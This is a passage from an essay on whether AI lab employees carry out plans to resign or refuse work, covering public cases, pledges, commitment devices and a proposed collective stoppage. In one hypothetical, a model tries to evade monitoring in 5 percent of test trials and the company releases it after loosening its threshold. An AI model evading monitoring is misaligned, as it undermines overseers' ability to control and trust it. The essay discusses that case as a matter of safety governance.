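In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the terms of these agreements. Altman apologised. OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. Kokotajlo had accepted the loss before he had any reason to expect this. His refusal probably also made leaving easier for others. In June he helped organise the open letter in which current and former employees of AI developers asked for the freedom to voice concerns.

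Kokotajlo's case shows that someone can give up a great deal of money when they leave, but he doesn't seem to have joined OpenAI with a plan to leave. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that he was already considering resigning before the board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, which means he stayed for at least five more months. He regrets that delay, but he doesn't regret joining, because he learned useful things and thinks he probably did some good. He also said that colleagues' views converge because what counts as reasonable inside a company depends on what most people there think and on their incentives. He therefore isn't surprised when they conclude that their own company should win the race.

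Other people have also left, some at a financial cost. Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his essay, and Jacob Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon. According to Michigan Public (2026), she said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

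### The people who signed a pledge

Some senior staff at Google signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons years before the company signed its own Pentagon contract. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, announced the pledge in July 2018. Signers promised not to help develop, make, trade or use these weapons, and not to "support" others in doing so. About 2,400 people signed, along with more than 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind. Turner lists Demis Hassabis, Jeff Dean and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, among the signers.

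None of the three resigned when Google signed the contract in April 2026. Turner asked how they could stay. One defense is that failing to prohibit autonomous weapons in a contract is not the same as supporting them. Turner replied that the three were still improving an AI system for a military that wanted such weapons, after Google had given up its power to restrict how the military used it. He also argued that not knowing what the Pentagon does with the system does not free them of responsibility.

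The pledge does not mention resigning, and a signer could sincerely interpret "support" more narrowly than Turner does. Turner acknowledges that Google appears to have withdrawn from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so staff with scruples may have had some influence. But he didn't insist that everyone resign. He thought a signer could honestly explain why staying was consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer held to it, or leave. Any of the three signers could have done either of the first two and kept their job. In the newsletter Transformer, he added that a pledge is supposed to bind people even when keeping it requires sacrifice.

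Dean left Google in August 2026, and Turner amended his essay to say that Dean was now honouring the pledge. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), Dean left after 27 years to start a company with a colleague, Sanjay Ghemawat. Sundar Pichai said they were leaving on good terms and that Google was investing in the new company. Dean may also have had the contract in mind, but a friendly departure three months later is weak evidence that he was keeping the pledge. In the same reshuffle, Hassabis became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Fortune (2026) reported that he had handed over DeepMind's daily operations and would spend more time on drug discovery.

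These people were prominent, had made a written public commitment, and could easily have found other work. If even they could stay without explaining themselves, a software engineer's private resolution seems unlikely to hold. But they had promised only to avoid a kind of work and had named no event that would make them leave, so each could decide for himself whether the contract counted as that kind of work.

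### The people nobody hears about

In a forum debate about working on capabilities at large developers, a participant who had blown the whistle at the media company News Corp said that whistleblowing was extremely difficult. They expected people who join with good intentions to become converts more often than whistleblowers. Another participant replied that the record was "pretty great" because several OpenAI employees had already spoken out, and that one whistleblower does more good than several converts do harm.

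The second part of this reply could be right. If a whistleblower does five times as much good as a convert does harm, the good and harm of joining balance when one person in six speaks out, ignoring what they could have achieved elsewhere. But the first part counts only the people who spoke. Suppose a developer behaves badly and ten people who had joined intending to leave in that case resign publicly. Newspapers would report the same ten resignations whether 12 people had joined with that intention or 200, but the share who followed through would be 83 percent in the first case and 5 percent in the second.

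People who planned to leave but stayed have little reason to announce it. Some may not remember having a plan. Others may have stayed for good reasons, because the company behaved better than they feared or because the event they were waiting for never happened.

Outsiders also miss some of the people who do follow through. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of future, more powerful AI, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He described the others as individually giving up. A few made public statements, but some of the rest may have quietly carried out a plan. Employees who refuse tasks attract even less attention. Leo Gao avoided capabilities work for five years at OpenAI, and most outsiders know this only because he wrote about it.

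Marta therefore can't use the famous resignations to estimate how likely she is to follow through. She might start with a rough estimate of 25 percent, the share of people at Stanford intending to leave who did so. A similar share of Amsterdam students refused or reported the experimenter. In her earlier calculation, joining was worthwhile only if her chance of following through was above 80 percent. To raise her estimate from 25 to 80 percent, she would need evidence about herself that is 12 times as common among people who follow through as among people who don't. For example, having once given up a good job on principle would be strong enough evidence if it were true of 60 percent of people who follow through and no more than 5 percent of those who don't. Few facts about an applicant are likely to separate the two groups that well.

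## What would make the plan more trustworthy?

Before she joins, Marta can take precautions to raise her chance of following through from about 25 percent towards the 80 percent she needs. She could write down what would make her leave, ask someone else to judge whether it has happened, and arrange her money so that she can afford to leave or has to pay if she stays.

### If-then plans

People who sincerely want to do something often miss the moment for it, or start arguing with themselves when it arrives. Psychologists have tested a simple remedy, a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". In one early experiment, Peter Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to write a report, within two days of Christmas Eve, on how they had spent it. Most of those who had chosen when and where they would write the report did so, compared with about a third of the others.

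Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of such plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006). The plans improved people's success by 0.65 standard deviations on average, so a typical planner did better than about 74 percent of the comparison group. In a 2024 review of 642 tests, Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The plans worked better when people were highly motivated and had rehearsed them.

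Assuming that these averages apply to Marta is generous. Even if they do, the effect is limited. If people's tendency to follow through forms a bell curve, with 25 percent of people above the level needed, shifting the whole curve up by 0.65 standard deviations would put about 49 percent above that level. The smallest effect in the 2024 review would put 34 percent above it. Reaching 80 percent would take a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations, more than twice the largest of these averages.

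Even those figures are probably too optimistic. Like the earlier research on intentions, many of the experiments concerned habits, which people can practise every day, whereas Marta's condition might come up once in three years. A runner who plans to go out at seven also knows when it is seven, but Marta may not be sure that her condition has been met, because a company whose model fails a test can question the test or describe the release as a trial.

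### Two exit conditions and one event

A plan to leave is more trustworthy if it includes a specific trigger and a deadline. Instead of writing "I'll leave if things get bad" before she joins, Marta could write that she will resign within 14 days if the company sells access to a model that failed a safety test required by the version of its published framework in force on the day she joins.

Two years later, the company tests a new model for attempts to evade monitoring. The model makes such attempts in 5 percent of trials, but the framework Marta saved allows a release only if the rate is 2 percent or lower. A rival has just released a stronger model, and managers say the test exaggerates the danger. They raise the limit to 6 percent, following the framework's own amendment procedure, and start selling their own model the next week.

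Under the first condition, Marta has to decide whether this counts as bad. It is worse than anything she has seen at the company, but the safety team has added a second monitoring system, and her manager listened carefully to her objections. Her next shares vest in six weeks. She stays, and she hasn't broken her word, because she can always imagine something worse that would count as bad.

With the second condition, she doesn't need to judge how bad 5 percent is. The limit was 2 percent when she joined, the model failed, and the company is selling it, so she has 14 days to leave. She could still stay, but she and anyone else who had read the condition would know she had broken it.

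Saving the old version matters because companies revise these documents. In a footnote to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith observed that such revisions, even properly approved ones, show the limits of relying on voluntary policies. Anthropic has since moved away from hard commitments in version 3.0 of its responsible scaling policy.

A precise condition can miss things. Marta's would not cover a military contract, or a model the company used internally but didn't sell. It can also be triggered by mistake, for example if a software fault produced the 5 percent result and a corrected test gives 1 percent. She could allow an exception for a retest completed before the release, but each exception gives her something else to argue about later.

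Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, doubts that he could draw such a line for a company. In an interview quoted in a comment on Carlsmith's announcement, Karnofsky, speaking for himself, said that as head of an AI developer he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it wanted to. If he wasn't sure, his decision would depend heavily on what a pause could achieve politically, so he couldn't say in advance which test result would make him stop. That is a good reason for a chief executive to avoid a rigid rule, since pausing by mistake could give a more reckless rival the lead. Marta can accept a cruder rule because her leaving too early would matter much less.

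### A date on which staying needs new reasons

A company can change too gradually to trigger a condition that depends on a single event. Zarkesh, an early employee who left Anthropic around the end of August 2026, gives an example in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing ahead as desirable. An employee waiting for a dramatic breach could have worked there throughout without having to reconsider.

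A fixed date forces a decision even if nothing dramatic happens, because on that date the default changes from staying to leaving. Marta could resolve to resign on 1 January 2029 unless she can write a one-page case for staying that doesn't rely on any reason she had when she joined.

Marta will probably find an excuse to stay past her deadline. She can make this harder by ruling out the most likely excuses in advance, including the importance of the next model and an approaching vesting date. But a deadline can also push out someone who should stay. If Marta has become the person who stops unsafe releases, she should have no trouble justifying in writing why she should stay, and a rule that made her resign anyway would do harm.

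### An outside judge

Marta could ask a friend to decide whether her condition has been met, which would guard against her reading the evidence in her own favour. Zarkesh's experience is a reason to choose someone from outside the company. Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left partly because of lost confidence that the world was better off with the company in it. Over the next three months, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with staff at other developers and people in AI safety and the media, and was surprised by how much some of those doubts grew.

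Colleagues may have kept a former employee's doubts from growing. But new acquaintances can influence people too, and someone who has just resigned has a motive to conclude that resigning was right. Someone who spends every week with critics of the company could be as biased as someone who works there.

The outside judge's main weakness is a lack of information. Marta can't show a friend confidential test results, and if she describes them from memory she may leave out the worst ones. A colleague could read the results but would own the same shares as Marta and have the same friends. The best solution is probably to base the condition on documents the company has to publish, which the judge can assess without Marta's help. That excludes much of what an insider knows, and Marta would still have to follow through on the judge's verdict by resigning.

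### What Joe Carlsmith stated in public

An employee who publishes a plan will be embarrassed to abandon it. Publishing also tells the employer about the plan, which removes much of the concern about dishonesty. Carlsmith's November 2025 statement is an unusually detailed example, though he did not join Anthropic with a plan to refuse work.

Carlsmith settled the rules on publishing before he started at Anthropic. By his account, he needs the company's approval for public writing specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also intended to keep the company's communications staff informally updated about his AI-related writing. He still expected some friction from social pressure, confidential information and being busy. If he couldn't do roughly the amount and type of public writing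 he wanted, he would view that as "a strong reason to leave".

This is the closest thing to an exit condition in the statement, and it is loose. Only he can say how much writing he wanted to do, and other reasons can outweigh a strong one. He also wrote that if he came to think the job was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave, though he thought he would more likely leave for better work elsewhere. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, but he doesn't say in the statement how to recognise it, and a reader asked what the conditions would be.

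Carlsmith had published many of his core views on AI before joining, and he planned to stay in touch with people who hold other views. But he refused to promise that his views wouldn't move closer to his colleagues', because he saw no strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions. He was right, since that would have been a promise to ignore evidence, but refusing also left him open to being persuaded for bad reasons. Someone more worried about that could instead promise to leave if a specified event happened, whatever they believed by then.

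Carlsmith's financial precaution was to keep his spending and commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. A reader called Adam asked why he would accept shares at all, when his work on Claude's character might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but said the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted to be able to give money away, and he cared about his own security and about perhaps having children. He said he would accept the shares for now and might give them up later.

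An Anthropic employee in the same discussion had made a legally binding pledge to give half their shares to charity. Such a pledge reduces the personal gain from staying quiet, although a donor may still want the donation to be as large as possible. Some participants thought owning shares could even make an internal warning more persuasive, because colleagues would see that the person raising it also stood to lose money.

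Outsiders can read what Carlsmith publishes and compare it with the 2025 statement. But unless he tells them, they can't know how much he spends, which essays he decided not to write, or whether he still holds his shares.

Carlsmith has kept writing publicly while working at Anthropic. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he argues that a company whose work could kill everyone should not be allowed to proceed until a neutral third party has certified that it meets clear safety standards, which he says is vastly more than AI companies have to do now. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), he discusses documents like the one he helped write for Claude. In both, he mentions that he works at Anthropic and speaks only for himself. He does seem to have real freedom to publish, since he can publicly call for laws that would bind his employer.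 It is harder to tell whether he could criticise a particular decision he had seen from inside, because such an essay might need the company's approval.

Publishing a plan can also backfire. Someone who has explained to thousands of readers why a job is justified may find it harder to admit that it no longer is. And a statement that doesn't specify what event would make its author leave also leaves its author free to stay, as the pledge against autonomous weapons did for the Google executives who had signed it.

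### Savings and forfeits

Savings reduce the fear of losing an income. If Marta spends $90,000 a year and has $180,000 in the bank, she can live for two years without a job. That makes leaving affordable, but she may still keep putting it off by raising the amount she thinks she needs. Savings also do little for an employee on a visa such as the H-1B, who has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job.

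A forfeit goes further by making her pay money if she stays. Economists call this a commitment contract. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested one on smokers in the Philippines in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). Smokers could pay their own money into a savings account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed and lost it to charity if they failed.

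Only 11 percent of the smokers who received the offer accepted it. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference remained when the researchers tested people by surprise after a year. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points (3 divided by 0.11).

An American trial by Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015) found the same reluctance to sign. Ninety percent of smokers offered a reward for quitting accepted, but only about 14 percent did when they first had to deposit $150 of their own money. Forfeits can change what people do, but most people avoid them. If Marta is willing to sign one, that is some evidence that she means to carry out her plan.

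She might give a lawyer $200,000, with irrevocable instructions to donate it to a cause she detests if she is still at the company 14 days after her condition for leaving is met. That may be too little, because in the earlier example leaving after a year would cost her $2.7 million in unvested shares. Staying and losing the deposit would still be much cheaper.

The smokers' contract also depended on a urine test, and there is no such test for whether a company has become reckless. A forfeit needs a condition as precise as Marta's second one, and a judge with enough information to apply it. Otherwise, the prospect of losing the money gives her even more reason to argue that the condition hasn't been met.

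### Promising to stop if enough others do

These precautions make Marta more likely to act, but they don't increase the effect of one person's action. A LessWrong post of May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed a pledge intended to increase that effect. Each signer would agree to stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier developer signed too. The post didn't specify K or N. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety projects.

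The list of developers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. The precedent was a recent moratorium in synthetic biology. Researchers stopped work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

The plan was to survey employees first and then build a secure website. Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the site would publish only the number of signers at each unnamed company. It would release the names if every company reached a set number of signers. Nobody would have to stop alone, and signers could see that threshold approaching and prepare for it.

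The post does not really solve the problem of verification. The website would have to confirm that a signer works at, say, OpenAI without OpenAI finding out, and the author doubts that anyone can authenticate a work email address without risk. It would also be hard to check afterwards whether people who stayed at their desks were doing only safety work.

Requiring every company to take part makes the pledge hard to trigger. If each of the seven companies had an independent 80 percent chance of reaching N, the chance of all seven reaching it would be only about 21 percent. With three companies, it would be about 51 percent, but a stoppage at three companies might just let the others catch up. One commenter estimated that the developers they considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind the leaders.

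A conditional pledge is useful to researchers who would gladly stop if others did, but see no point in stopping alone. Carlsmith describes a country in a similar position. In his example, the country expects a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. It has a reason to rush if the rival will, but it may well prefer to go slowly if the rival does the same. The pledge would not restrain anyone who preferred to keep working while everyone else stopped, because nothing could force them to honour it.

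The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up. Nobody seems to have done so, and there is no sign that anyone has signed such a pledge. Visa problems, lost pay and dismissal are obvious deterrents. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* pointed out that union contracts already address such problems, for example with strike funds, immigration clauses and shares that keep vesting during a strike.

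Two months later, in July 2026, employees did sign a less demanding letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for tools to slow automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures by 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026). Leo Gao signed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted him as saying that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

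But the letter committed nobody to stop work. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praised its wording for letting people support preparations for a slowdown even if they thought it was too early to begin one. The letter's success shows that many employees want the option of slowing down, but it is very little evidence of how many would give up months of pay. Almost a quarter of the signers withheld their names even though the letter required no action from them, which suggests that far fewer people would sign a pledge to stop work.

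If someone set up the pledge, it could also become an excuse. Marta could sign it, keep building tests she considers harmful, and tell her friends she is ready to stop as soon as enough people at Alibaba are.
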